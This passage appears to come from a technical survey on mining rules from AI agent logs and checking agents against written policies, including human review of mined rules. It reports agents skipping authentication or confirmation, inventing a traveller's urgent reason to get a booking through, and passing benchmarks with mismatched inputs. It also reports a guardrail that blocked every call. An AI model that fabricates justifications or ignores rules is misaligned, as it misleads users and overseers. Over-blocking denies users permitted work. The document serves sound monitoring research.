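Suppose a log shows 12 of 20 support employees reading orders. A rule that lets the whole department read orders grants eight permissions not seen in the log. If w_o is high, the miner may instead produce a list of the 12 employees. If w_o is very low, it may produce an even shorter rule that lets everyone in the company read orders. The user sets the weights, so the log alone does not determine how permissive the policy will be. AgentGuardian prompts its language model for a short list of patterns that covers every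 legitimate input, but describes no similar penalty for covering too much. This may explain why a policy meant for two folders included a pattern that matches nearly any text file.

Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues (2019) argue for generalising in *The Next 700 Policy Miners*. If most students at a university have used a computer room, the policy should admit all students. But a rule based on what most people do can admit a group that should not have access. Suppose 90 of 100 employees have read orders and the other ten are all contractors. A rule that lets all employees read orders agrees with 90% of the cases, even though none of the contractors has read one.

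Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin studied how to mine attribute-based access control (ABAC) rules from sparse logs (*Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs*, 2018). Cotrini Jimenez's thesis presents a method for measuring over-permissiveness and an algorithm, Rhapsody, that finds exactly the rules that are significant, reliable and succinct. According to the thesis, the other algorithms for mining ABAC rules do not guarantee this.

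### Deviation as an alarm

Defenders of these systems can reply that a deviation is worth investigating even if it doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Liu and colleagues describe TraceAegis as flagging runs for further investigation. Nobody had to foresee the attack that moved the runtime check after the report, or write a rule against invented file names. Cotrini and colleagues suggest a similar use for mined access policies, in which an administrator compares the mined policy with the current one, looks at permissions that nobody uses, and decides whether employees need them.

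This is a good argument for raising alarms, but a weaker one for automatic blocking. Suppose an agent has 1,000 sessions a day, ten of them abnormal, and TraceAegis performs as well as it did on the hospital task with DeepSeek-V3. It would catch nine or ten of the abnormal sessions and raise about 33 false alarms. A reviewer would read about 43 sessions instead of 1,000. If the software blocked the flagged sessions automatically, it would turn away about 33 legitimate users a day.

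Such an alarm, like the surprise scores of Cho and colleagues, misses violations that have become routine, so the company would still need a written rule against issuing refunds without confirmation.

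## Whether a mined rule states what was intended

A miner reports that something always happened, for example that an order lookup came before every refund. To enforce this as a rule, we have to know that the lookup must come first. Getting from the report to the rule takes an argument with four premises:

1. The log covers the situations in which the rule matters.
2. In those situations, the agent mostly does what the people responsible for it intend.
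3. What the agent always does there is something those people require, and not a habit or an effect of the surrounding software.
4. The event names can express what they meant.

A rule that holds throughout the log is probably intended if all four premises are true, but the miner returns rules of the same form with the same scores even if one is false. In the refund log, the company intended two of the 40 candidate rules (odds of 1 to 19). Of the 12 candidates that passed the confidence threshold of 0.85, it intended one (odds of 1 to 11). Passing the threshold therefore raised the odds that a rule was intended by a factor of only about 1.7.

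### Situations that the log may not cover

A rule can have high support even when the log tests it poorly. Suppose every customer starts with a message like "Please refund order 17, and yes, I'm sure." The rule that a confirmation precedes every refund would then have high support and perfect confidence, whether or not the agent would have waited for a confirmation. The rule matters when a customer hesitates or only asks what a refund would involve, but the log contains no such customer, so the operator can't tell how the agent would treat one.

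Operators often have the most data about their easiest cases. The mined rules don't show which cases are missing, because a log of decisive customers yields the same rule as a log of hesitant customers whose wishes the agent respected.

### How often the agent obeys

The agent broke the company's confirmation rule in a quarter of its refunds, so the rule fell below the confidence threshold, even though the company still wants it followed. In general, the more often an agent breaks the intended rules, the fewer of them a miner can recover from its log.

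In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) compared three models' runs on τ²-bench with the rules in the agents' prompts. One rule forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule 449 times, GPT-4.1 broke it 29 times, and o4-mini never did. A miner would find the rule in o4-mini's log with perfect confidence. In Claude's log, 128 of 140 runs contain a violation, so the miner would report that the agent usually does the opposite, even though the prompt was just as clear to Claude as to o4-mini.

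The models' positions are reversed for the rule that an agent must authenticate a customer before changing the customer's account. Only o4-mini broke this rule, which it did seven times. A company that mined o4-mini's log would get a perfect score for a rule about message format and a lower score for this one, which concerns security.

Ammons and colleagues could use testing to justify the same premise for programs. Operators test agents too, but an agent can pass outcome tests for months while skipping a step that does not affect the outcome.

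### Habits and effects of the software

Suppose an order lookup precedes every refund, however many runs we collect. There are at least three possible explanations. The company may require the lookup, the model may tend to look things up first, or the refund tool may need an internal order number that only the lookup returns. In the last case no agent could break the rule, so enforcing it would have no effect.

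Conventional software has similar regularities that nobody promised. *NonDex* (Gyori, Lambeth and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that detects code which relies on them. Its example is Java's HashSet, a collection whose specification does not set the order in which a program receives its elements. An implementation may still return them in a stable order, and code that assumes this order can fail. A miner that used logs from only that implementation would report the order as a rule.

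Cho and colleagues found that one state machine fits the runs of four models, which is evidence against a regularity being one model's quirk. But the four models had the same prompts, tools and tasks, and three of them came from the same company. A regularity they share is intended if the prompt demands it, but may not be if they share it because a tool will not work otherwise or because their training was similar. The agreement between the models is consistent with all of these explanations.

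The shared machine also conceals the differences that Sharma and colleagues found between GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which were both among the four models.

An operator can tell the explanations apart by changing one possible cause at a time. For the lookup, the operator could delete the sentence about lookups from the prompt, or let the refund tool accept a customer's name instead of an order number. If the lookups stop after the first change, the agent was following an instruction. If they stop after the second, the cause was the tool's requirement for an order number. If they continue after both changes, the cause is most likely a habit of the model.

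### What the events leave out

The events may leave out the detail that a rule depends on, as with the refund of order 18 after the customer had confirmed order 17. The *MENTOR* paper describes a task from SOP-Bench, a benchmark of office procedures, in which the agent has to look up a patient's details, such as their insurance status, and then use the results to register the patient. The benchmark's registration tool ignores what the agent enters and returns the correct stored answer, and the scoring program does not read the inputs either.

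As a result, 68% of the "successful" runs by the Qwen3 model and 48% of those by Llama 3.1 contained a registration that did not match the lookup results. These runs still called the right tools in the right order. A miner would correctly infer from them that lookups come before registration, but the procedure is meant to make the agent use what it looked up.

Adding more fields helps only if their contents are true. In another of the paper's tests, a travel manual allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason. Agents whose booking failed for lack of a reason often invented one and tried again. The log then contains a stated reason before the booking, just as it would if the traveller really had one.

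### An audit of written and mined specifications

The most thorough test of whether mined rules identify mistakes comes from conventional software. Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016), in *How Good are the Specs?*, checked existing specifications of the Java API, the standard library that Java programs call. Before this study, most evaluations of mined rules had been small, and researchers usually decided for themselves which violations were bugs. The later journal version by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, gives the full design:

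1. The researchers took 182 specifications that other people had written by hand from the Java documentation, and 17 that a miner had inferred from recorded executions.
2. They ran the tests of 200 open-source projects while a monitoring tool, JavaMOP, reported every violation. They used about 18,000 handwritten tests and 2.1 million generated ones.
3. Reviewers read the code at each violation they selected and decided whether it was a bug or a false alarm. Two people usually did this independently, and a third confirmed the bugs.
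4. They sent the suspected bugs to the projects' developers, usually with a proposed fix.

This took more than 1,200 hours. The percentages below are shares of the alarms, so they can't be compared with the false-alarm rates in the previous section, which were shares of harmless runs.

| | Written | Mined |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Specifications that led to a bug | 11 | 3 |
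| Violations that reviewers could classify | 640 | 190 |
| False alarms | 530 (82.8%) | 186 (97.9%) |

The researchers used the mined specifications to find and report 95 distinct bugs, of which developers accepted 76 and rejected only three. But nearly every violation of a mined specification was harmless, so a programmer who treated these specifications as requirements would have needlessly changed a great deal of working code.

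The written specification with the most violations requires a program to call hasNext, which checks whether a collection has another element, before it calls next, which fetches that element. Research papers often use this precedence rule as their standard example. Of its 154 classified violations, 150 were false alarms. Calling next without the check may be safe, for instance because the program has just added an element. The miner had found almost the same rule, and 101 of its 103 violations were false alarms.

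That single rule does not explain the difference between written and mined specifications. Without it, the share of false alarms would be 78% for the written ones and still 98% for the mined ones. But the comparison covers only 17 mined specifications, all from one research group, and the researchers had set aside another 206 from the same source because of problems with them. They also left out 21 written specifications that were broken or could only produce false alarms, so the true share of false alarms for written specifications is higher than 83%.

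Three years later, Legunsen and colleagues repeated the test of written specifications on 18 larger and better-maintained projects. The results were similar, with false alarms making up 86% of the violations they inspected. They did not retest mined specifications because these had found so few bugs.

We can't apply these percentages directly to agents. The share of false alarms depends on how many real mistakes the code contains, and mature Java projects that pass their tests contain few. An agent that often skips a confirmation would produce a higher share of justified alarms. But the audit shows that most of a rule's alarms can be false even when the rule comes from official documentation. The specifications whose writers had rated a violation as an error, the highest of three severity levels, had the highest share of false alarms, at 91%.

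### Rules taken from prompts

An agent usually comes with a statement of intent that is independent of its log, namely its instructions. AgentPex, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, turns those instructions into rules and checks runs against them:

1. A language model reads the agent's prompt and the descriptions of its tools. It lists the explicit rules in several categories, such as the content of replies, the order of steps and the permitted inputs to tools. It is told not to infer unstated rules.
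2. From the customer's request, the model also predicts which tool calls the task requires and how the task should end.
3. A language model then compares each run with each category of rules and gives a score from 0 to 100.

Sharma and colleagues applied the method to 424 runs from airline, retail and telecom customer service. They used GPT-5 mini to extract the rules and judge the runs. For the airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect outcome, 48 broke at least one procedural rule.

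This proportion, 83%, is less alarming than it sounds, because a single kind of violation, writing to the customer while calling a tool, could account for nearly all of it. Only 12 of Claude's 140 runs were free of this violation, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must contain it. A count of broken rules doesn't show how much each one matters. The skipped authentications by o4-mini were much rarer than this violation but much more serious.

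The extracted rules can also be wrong. The researchers checked ten of them by hand against the telecom prompt. Nine were accurate, and one left out the condition under which it applied. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be anywhere from below 1% to 45%. They also checked 13 reported violations and found no false ones, but the true share of false alarms could still be as high as about 21%.

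AgentPex checks for some behavior that the prompt doesn't specify. In one airline run, the agent cancelled two duplicate bookings as the customer had asked, and AgentPex marked it down for not confirming afterward that the cancellations had gone through. That step came from the predicted plan, which a language model generated. It may be good practice, but skipping it is weaker evidence of disobedience than breaking a rule in the prompt.

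A prompt can also state a rule more strictly than its author intended. The airline agent's prompt requires it to use a calculator tool for arithmetic, but Claude sometimes added two prices correctly without it. Sharma and colleagues point out that prompts rarely distinguish commands from advice. Only the developer can say whether the calculator is essential or just a precaution.

### Rules translated from manuals

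MENTOR translates a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking business trips, into LTL formulas and conditions on the inputs of tool calls. Three language-model agents do the translation. One writes the formulas. Another reads the manual separately, invents example runs, and labels each as compliant or not. A program evaluates the formulas on these runs and reports every mismatch with the labels, and the two agents revise the formulas or the labels. The third agent settles whatever they can't agree on.

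The resulting rules can cover situations that no log contains. One rule in the travel example is

G(distance_small → G ¬booked_flight),

which means that once the agent learns that a route is shorter than 500 km, it may never book a flight for that route. A miner could find this rule only if the log contained short trips and the agent had handled them properly.

MENTOR also blocks calls that would make it impossible to comply later and suggests calls that would move the task forward. The researchers measured the share of tasks that an agent completed while following the manual in all five attempts. With GPT-5.4 mini, this share rose from 21% to 40% on retail tasks adapted from τ²-bench, and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, from 23% to 26% on retail and from 55% to 64% on airline.

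The same four researchers had built the benchmark behind these figures, which also relies on formal checks derived from manuals. Part of the improvement could therefore come from an interpretation of the manuals that MENTOR and the benchmark share. But MENTOR also helped on AgentOrca, a benchmark by other researchers. On its banking tasks, the share rose from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, and from 82% to 90% for the stronger Qwen3.6.

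The *MENTOR* paper acknowledges that agreement between the formulas and the example runs does not prove that the formulas are right. Claude Opus 5 did the whole translation, so if it misunderstood a sentence in the same way when writing the formulas and when labelling the runs, the two would still agree. The agent's compliance also varied with the model that translated the rules. On one set of office tasks, the Qwen3 agent complied in all three attempts on 64% of tasks with rules by Claude Opus 5, but on only 34% with rules by Claude Sonnet. On the retail tasks, it did so on 39% with the Opus rules and 46% with the Sonnet rules.

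A translation that loses a condition, as one of the rules from AgentPex did, can be badly wrong. An airline manual required the customer's confirmation before any action that updates the booking database. In a comparison with MENTOR, DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether actions comply with a policy, also applied this requirement to simple searches. It blocked 50 calls in a row, so the agent never booked anything.

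Log and written policy can be wrong in different ways, which makes it useful to compare them:

| | Agent nearly always complies | Agent often does not comply | Situation absent from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy states the rule** | The written rule describes actual practice | Possible misconduct, or a badly written rule | Only the policy gives guidance |
| **Policy does not state the rule** | A habit, a software effect, or an unwritten requirement | No sign of a requirement | No evidence either way |

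Mining is most useful in the bottom left cell. Companies have requirements that nobody wrote down because everyone took them for granted. A miner can reveal these, but it can't tell them apart from habits such as sending a note after each refund. The miner drops the confirmation rule, in the top middle cell, though a check against the policy would catch it.

### Rules from records of people's work

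A record of competent people doing a job might be a better guide to what an agent should do than the agent's own log. Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*. They collected 21,488 events from eight years of work on Commitizen, an open-source programming tool. Their software sorted the 589 contributors into eight roles, such as issue reporter, technical writer and maintainer, and mined each role's activities. A language-model system then used the results to write agents to help with the project.

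Bala and colleagues mined Declare constraints to use as rules about what an agent may do. They set a minimum support of 0.5, where support is the share of cases in which a constraint holds, so a rule could qualify even if people had broken it in half of the cases. They call the constraints "normative" and use them as guardrails. They infer what should happen from what did happen, as when rules are mined from an agent's log, but their threshold is much lower than the 0.85 used for the refund log.

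For example, one constraint requires the event "closed" to occur at least once, so every reported issue would have to be closed. Most issues in a project do get closed eventually, but a maintainer would not want an agent to close an unresolved one to satisfy a rule. The generated description of the issue-reporting agent includes a warning not to close issues "without strong resolution evidence".

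The log also recorded only one type of activity for six of the eight roles, so those roles had no order to mine. The other two, issue reporters and automated accounts, produced most of the events.

Ten students and researchers then read descriptions of four of the agents and rated the descriptions from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for how clearly they stated each agent's tasks, but only 2 for how clearly they stated when the agent could act alone or had to wait for approval. The low rating is unsurprising because a repository records that someone merged a change but usually not why that person was allowed to. The ratings also came from people reading descriptions rather than using the agents, and most of the ten were not practising engineers.

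Learning from people also assumes that what is appropriate for a person is appropriate for an agent. An experienced maintainer may skip a review because colleagues trust her judgement. A miner would record the missing review, and the agent would then be allowed to skip reviews even though it had not earned the same trust.

### Tests by intervention

We can create a revealing case rather than wait for one to appear in the log. Researchers have done this for conventional programs. Dallmeier and colleagues (2010) filled gaps in the log by generating tests that call a program's functions in situations where no recorded run had called them, then used the results to extend the mined model. Gabel and Su (2012) tested whether a mined rule was necessary by changing a program so that it broke the rule. If the program still worked, the rule was not a real requirement.

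Gabel and Su's test would correctly dismiss the hasNext rule in a program where another element is already known to exist. It would also identify the note in the refund log as a habit, because if we replay a proper refund in a simulated shop without the note, the customer still gets the money. But the customer also gets the money without the identity check, as run 7 showed, so the test would discard one of the company's two intended rules.

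A program that reads from a closed file fails immediately, but a refund issued without an identity check does no visible harm until an impostor asks for one. An experiment to see whether the agent still works without the check therefore has to include an impostor, and someone has to decide beforehand that paying the impostor counts as a failure.

Lin and colleagues test agents by intervention, using the workflow graph that they mine from conversations. A workflow boundary is a point at which a correct agent has to check something before it continues. The boundary tests work as follows:

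1. A language model goes through the locations in the graph and writes a test for each. The test includes a route to that location, a change to what the user does there, and criteria for success and failure.
2. Another language model plays the user. It starts a fresh session, follows the route and then makes the change.
3. A separate judge reads the conversation and decides whether the agent passed.

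In one airline conversation, the agent checked that a booking was eligible for cancellation, asked the customer to confirm, and cancelled only after the customer said yes. The log alone doesn't show whether the agent would have cancelled without that confirmation. A boundary test can have the customer say yes before the agent has asked, or insist on cancelling a booking that the agent has just refused to cancel.

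Lin and colleagues ran the method on four agents and covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries per agent. A language model that wrote tests from the same conversations without the graph covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer. The mined graph therefore helped show where to test, even though nobody treated it as a statement of how the agent should behave.

The tests still depend on an outside standard for what was intended. A language model writes the criteria for passing, and it could mistake something the agent usually does for an intended limit. To measure this error, the researchers used an auditor that could read each agent's source code, and it found false-alarm rates of 3% to 7%. An operator who has the code or the policy can make the same comparison, but an outside tester who sees only the chat can't.

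One attempt per test is also too few, because an agent can act differently each time. If an agent pays a hesitant customer without confirmation a quarter of the time, a single attempt has a 75% chance of missing the fault. Eleven independent attempts reduce that chance to below 5%.

### Mining the log of an agent that obeys mined rules

Suppose the company enforces the rules that the miner returns and later mines the agent's new log. Every enforced rule will hold without exception because the software now prevents violations. This would be true even if the rules were useless, so the new log doesn't confirm them.

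Repeated mining also makes bad rules accumulate. In the refund log, a refund followed 80% of order lookups, so the rule "an R follows every L" fell short of the 0.85 threshold. If the agent's behaviour stays the same and the company mines ten new sessions every month, there is a 38% chance each month that nine or ten of the lookups lead to a refund and the rule passes. The chance that it passes at least once in five months is about 90%.

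Once the rule passes, the guardrail could block a session from ending until the agent has paid a refund, much as MENTOR keeps an agent from finishing while a duty is open. Every later session would then satisfy the rule, so its confidence would be 1.00 and it would never leave the list. A larger log would make this accident less likely, but a rule that entered the list by chance would still stay there once enforced.

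Meanwhile, the confirmation rule may remain unenforced for some time. The agent continues to skip confirmations, and if the company trains a new model on runs that satisfy all the enforced rules, the training data will include runs in which the agent skipped them.

The company can weaken this loop by logging every call the agent proposes, including those the guardrail blocks. The miner can then measure what the agent tried to do. But a blocked agent often receives an explanation and adjusts its next steps, so only its behaviour before the first block in a session is unaffected by the guardrail. The company can also run a sample of sessions in a simulated shop without the guardrail. AgentGuardian and TraceAegis, which treat normal runs as the standard, would need such a precaution if operators retrained them on runs that the systems themselves had allowed.

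Training an agent to follow mined rules is harder to undo than blocking actions that violate them. A guardrail leaves the agent itself unchanged, so the operator can switch it off and see what the agent would otherwise do. After training, the agent may no longer propose actions that violate the rules, and the log then cannot show whether those actions would have been acceptable. For example, the agent might never again process a valid refund by looking up the order before checking the customer's identity.

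### Mined rules as descriptions

None of these objections applies to a mined rule used only to describe what the agent did. Such a description needs a representative log and accurate events, but the agent need not have behaved well. Descriptions of this kind have at least three practical uses.

The first is regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something. An operator can mine rules before and after a change of model or prompt and compare them. If the agent stopped writing notes after refunds, somebody should find out why, even if nobody required the notes, because another program, such as one that prepares the accounts, may depend on them. Lin and colleagues likewise design their tests so that operators can rerun them whenever the agent changes.

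Mined rules can also reveal drift, a gradual change in behaviour without any deliberate update. A rule that fails the confidence threshold is still useful for this, because an operator can track its confidence over time. Suppose the agent obtains confirmation before 75% of its refunds, and this falls to 60%. With about 150 refunds from each period, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting the fall. An operator who tracks 40 rules at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false signals in each comparison, so a change in one rule is a reason to look at some runs before drawing conclusions.

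The third use is documentation. A new employee who takes over an agent can learn what the agent normally does, and in what order, from a list of mined rules. Each entry should give the rule's support and confidence and the model and prompt that produced the log, and it should use "does" instead of "must". The employee then knows that the agent confirms three quarters of its refunds, which the written policy would not show.

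For all three uses, the operator should keep an old log as a fixed baseline. If the operator compares each month's log only with the previous one, a monthly drop of two percentage points in the share of refunds the agent confirms will usually go unnoticed, and after a year that share will be barely half.

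## How people review mined rules

A mined rule that only describes an agent's behavior can go into the documentation unchanged. Before a company enforces a rule, somebody has to review it and decide whether the company requires that behavior. In the refund log, for example, a note follows every refund, but nobody asked for the notes.

The reviewer also decides whether the rule covers the right cases. A rule is too broad if it forbids acceptable runs, and too narrow if it allows runs it should forbid. "No refund before a confirmation" would be too broad for a shop that corrects its own billing errors without asking the customer. It would be too narrow for a shop that wants every refund confirmed, because it would allow a run in which the customer agreed to one refund and the agent then paid three.

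Someone must also choose what happens when the agent breaks the rule. The software could block the refund, ask an employee, or only record the violation. In AgentSpec, the rule system that AutoSpec builds on, each rule has an enforcement action as well as a condition. The log contains no evidence about which action to choose. The safe and unsafe labels that Ma and colleagues used can show which runs a rule should flag, but not whether to block them.

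### Labelling groups of runs

A reviewer can read the runs behind a rule instead of the rule itself, and mark each run as good or bad. This takes no knowledge of logic, but there may be thousands of runs. *Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis* (Ammons, Mandelin and colleagues, 2003) presents Cable, a tool that groups similar runs so that a person can examine groups instead of single runs.

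The grouping method, concept analysis, starts from a table of objects and their properties. For the refund log, the objects are the runs, and the properties can be the direct steps from one event to the next. For a set of runs A, let A′ be the set of steps that all of them contain. For a set of steps B, let B′ be the set of runs that contain all of those steps. The pair (A, B) is a concept if A′ = B and B′ = A, which means that the runs in A share exactly the steps in B and no other run contains all of those steps.

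The log has ten concepts, counting one that contains every run and one that contains none. Four of the others are:

| Steps that the runs share | Runs |
|---|---|
| start → V, V → L | All except 7 |
| L → C, C → R, R → N | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| start → V, V → L, L → R, R → N | 8, 9 |
| start → L, L → C, C → R, R → N | 7 |

A reviewer who labels by procedure could mark runs 8 and 9 as bad, then run 7 as bad, then everything else as good. That takes three decisions instead of ten, and it would still take three if the log had a thousand runs with the same four sequences.

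*Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis* tested Cable on specifications from Strauss, the researchers' own miner. On average, reviewing with Cable took less than a third as many decisions as reading every run, and in one case it took 28 instead of 224. These figures don't measure time or mistakes, and a decision about a varied group may take longer than one about a single run.

Labelling by group is safe only if every run in the group should get the same label. If the agent refunds order 18 after the customer confirmed order 17, the run's sequence is still V L C R N, so it is grouped with the five proper refunds and labelled good when the reviewer labels the whole group good.

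*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents. In one example, an agent controls access to protected resources. Its ambiguous prompt read, "Users are generally allowed. Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted." The agent could take this to mean rejecting only users with both faults, or users with either. The researchers asked it 100 times whether to admit Trudy, who was authorised but untrusted, and got 98 valid runs.

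Their software grouped the answers by meaning, and a language model named each group after reading three of its runs. One group of 58 runs was named "Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted", and another of 37 was named "Apology and refusal". The researchers ignored three runs that formed groups of their own. A user then picked the desirable group, and this one choice supplied the labels for the rest of the analysis. A language model used the differences between the groups to write corrections to the prompt, including an instruction to refuse if either condition holds. Accuracy rose from 50% to 87%.

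The user makes only one judgement for 95 runs, which is very little work, but that judgement depends heavily on how the software formed and named the groups. The software compared the text of the final answers, so a refusal that the agent reached without checking Trudy's status could fall into the same group as a proper one. David and colleagues record the user's choice only as "cluster 1", which could mean either large group, although the expected answer was a refusal. Their larger experiments took labels from benchmarks, so those experiments don't show how well people choose between groups.

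### How accurately people judge generated conditions

Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, measured how well people classify the likely invariants that the Daikon tool infers. The participants were 11 graduate students at one Korean university and 19 undergraduates at another. Each received a small Java class implementing a stack, a matrix or a polynomial function. The students first wrote five invariants of their own to get to know the code, then marked 84 to 127 generated ones as correct or incorrect. To find the right answers, the researchers ran long random tests and examined every surviving invariant by hand.

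On average, the students misjudged 9% to 32% of the correct invariants and 26% to 59% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the university. Their review helped least with the stack, for which 35% of the generated invariants were incorrect. The undergraduates accepted about 75% of the correct ones and 59% of the incorrect ones, so about 30% of the invariants they accepted were still incorrect. The graduate students who reviewed the matrix class reduced the incorrect share from 18% to 7%.

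Staats and colleagues couldn't explain why some students did better than others. Neither grades nor years of programming experience predicted accuracy, and longer invariants weren't consistently harder. But a few invariants misled almost everyone. According to one of these, reading the top of the stack returns "null", a special empty value, exactly when the stack is empty. This is wrong because a program can put a null on the stack and read it back. Daikon's inference missed this exception, and so did the students, who expected the same behavior. A reviewer of agent rules could similarly mistake "no refund before an order lookup" for a requirement because it sounds sensible.

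The researchers told the students to assume that the program was right, so an invariant was correct if the program could never violate it, and the students could check this in the source code. A reviewer of an agent's rules has no such code and must instead judge what the company intends. That may be easier for someone who knows the company's procedures, but this experiment didn't test that.

An earlier study by Nimmer and Ernst found that people could usually remove incorrect invariants easily. Its participants had a program that checked the invariants against the code, while the students worked from printouts, so good tools may matter more than talented reviewers.

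Programmers make similar errors with the output of language models. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are conditions that a program checks while it runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a rule is right. Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit.

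Such error rates are especially harmful for mined rules, because most mined rules are unintended. Suppose a reviewer with the same accuracy checks the 12 rules from the refund log that passed the 0.85 threshold, only one of which the company intends. On average, the reviewer would accept 0.74 × 1 = 0.74 intended rules and 0.51 × 11 = 5.6 unintended ones, so the share of intended rules would rise only from 8% to 12%.

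### Misreading temporal formulas

Temporal operators make the reviewer's task harder. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods. Participants read constraints in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for quantities that change over time, and judged whether the constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a capture-the-flag game on a grid.

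Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The participants tended to call specifications valid, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education also affected the results. Siu and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the common belief that people can readily use formal specifications to check a system.

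One cause is that people misunderstand what the operators mean. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) studied these misconceptions among researchers and learners. Its four rounds of surveys, conducted over more than two years, included questions such as whether certain runs satisfy a given formula. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to LTLf and found mistakes even among experts.

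The operator "until" is easy to misread. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two interpretations of "x until y". In LTL, x must be true at every moment before y becomes true. The other interpretation adds that x must become false when y becomes true. One of the paper's formulas means "no cookie until the homework is done". The formula does not require a cookie afterward, though a child would expect one. A reviewer who read the confirmation rule the way the child does would think it requires the agent to pay once the customer confirms, and might reject a rule that the company needs.

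A missing operator is also easy to overlook. The formula R → F N looks like "a note follows every refund", but without a G in front it requires a note only if the first event of the run is a refund. It is therefore true of V L C R, in which the agent issues a refund later in the run and never sends a note.

Training may help. brownplt's *LTL Tutor*, a program from the same research group, gives exercises aimed at common misconceptions and adapts them to the learner's answers. But people who know a company's requirements often wouldn't take a course in logic.

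### Ratings from practitioners

The rules in AutoSpec have no temporal operators, which should make them easier to read. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners to compare these rules with a language-model classifier. Each practitioner had more than a year of experience in developing or deploying machine-learning systems. They considered four scenarios, two with code and two with household robots. For each scenario, they saw the agent's run, the correct label, and each method's explanation of its decision. They then rated both methods from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent):

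| Question | AutoSpec | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: how easily can you understand the decision? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Actionability: how easily could you modify the method to improve it? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust: how confident would you be in deploying it? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

Ten practitioners compared the methods on three questions in each of four scenarios, for a total of 120 comparisons. They preferred AutoSpec in 101 and rated the methods equally in the other 19. With AutoSpec, they could see which predicate had triggered a rule and suggest exact changes to it. The classifier's explanations read well, but the practitioners doubted that changing its prompt would have only the intended effect.

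The study measured practitioners' opinions and did not test whether they could catch a wrong rule. They already knew the correct label, so they did not have to work out whether a decision was right. High trust ratings are also weak evidence of accuracy, because Kaufman and Murali's programmers were much less accurate when judging incorrect assertions than when judging correct ones, but about as confident. The study compared AutoSpec only with the classifier, so we can't tell whether people understand AutoSpec's edited rules better than the original expert rules or a plain English policy.

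A stronger test would hide the labels and include some faulty rules. For example, the network-call rule exempts every package manager, even one that installs malicious software. The researchers could count how many practitioners notice this gap before approving the rule.

### Asking about disputed runs

A reviewer can choose between two rules without reading either. When customer complaints supply the labels, "no refund before a confirmation" and "no refund directly after a lookup" both fit the refund log but disagree about V L N R and V L C L R. A program can describe these runs in words and ask about each:

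- The agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, sends a note and pays the refund. The customer never confirms. Should the company allow this?
- The agent checks the customer's identity and looks up the order. The customer confirms, the agent looks at the order again, and then it pays the refund. Should the company allow this?

The two answers determine what remains:

| V L N R | V L C L R | What fits the answers |
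|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Allow | No refund before a confirmation |
| Allow | Forbid | No refund directly after a lookup |
| Forbid | Forbid | Both rules together |
| Allow | Allow | Neither rule by itself |

One question would be enough if exactly one of the rules were right. The second answer tests that assumption. A reviewer at the shop would presumably forbid V L N R and allow V L C L R, leaving only the confirmation rule.

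These answers would not rule out "a run with a refund also has a confirmation", which agrees with the confirmation rule on both runs. Separating the two requires an answer about V L R C N, where the agent pays the refund first and asks for confirmation afterward. In the best case, each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so ten answers could distinguish up to 1,024. This works for rival explanations of the same labels, but not for a list of separate rules, because the company might require any number of them.

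The reviewer may also reject a run for a reason unrelated to the two rules. In the log, a note follows every refund, but V L N R and V L C L R both end with the refund, so the reviewer might forbid them because the final note is missing. The program should add N to the end of each run, which does not change what either rule allows. It could also show V L C N R N, which differs from V L N R N only in the confirmation. If the reviewer allows V L C N R N and forbids V L N R N, the missing confirmation must be the reason.

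None of the experiments described above tested this kind of review, so we don't know how accurate it is. It does keep reviewers from misreading operators, and the questions are about conduct that a shop employee understands. The reviewer should see realistic messages along with the sequence of events, because whether a customer has really agreed can depend on the wording.

### A review sheet for each rule

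Staats and colleagues had expected a person who looks at a generated invariant either to think of a counterexample or to accept it. A review sheet can supply the counterexample. It should show the nearest violating run, which is the run that breaks the rule and differs as little as possible from an ordinary one. If the log contains no such run, a program can construct one. Here are the sheets for two of the rules:

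| | No refund before a confirmation | A note follows every refund |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 8 runs | 8 runs |
| Exceptions | Runs 8 and 9 | None |
| Nearest violating run | V L R N, as in run 8 | V L C R, constructed |
| Origin of the labels | Customer complaints; run 7 counted as good | No labels used |
| Source of the events | C comes from customers' messages, R from tool calls | Tool calls only |
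| Response to a violation | For the reviewer to choose | For the reviewer to choose |

The constructed run V L C R makes the second rule easy to judge. The customer's identity is correct, the customer agreed and the money arrived, so the reviewer can ask whether anything is wrong. If the accounts department needs the note, the company does require the rule. If nobody can name a problem, the note is probably a habit.

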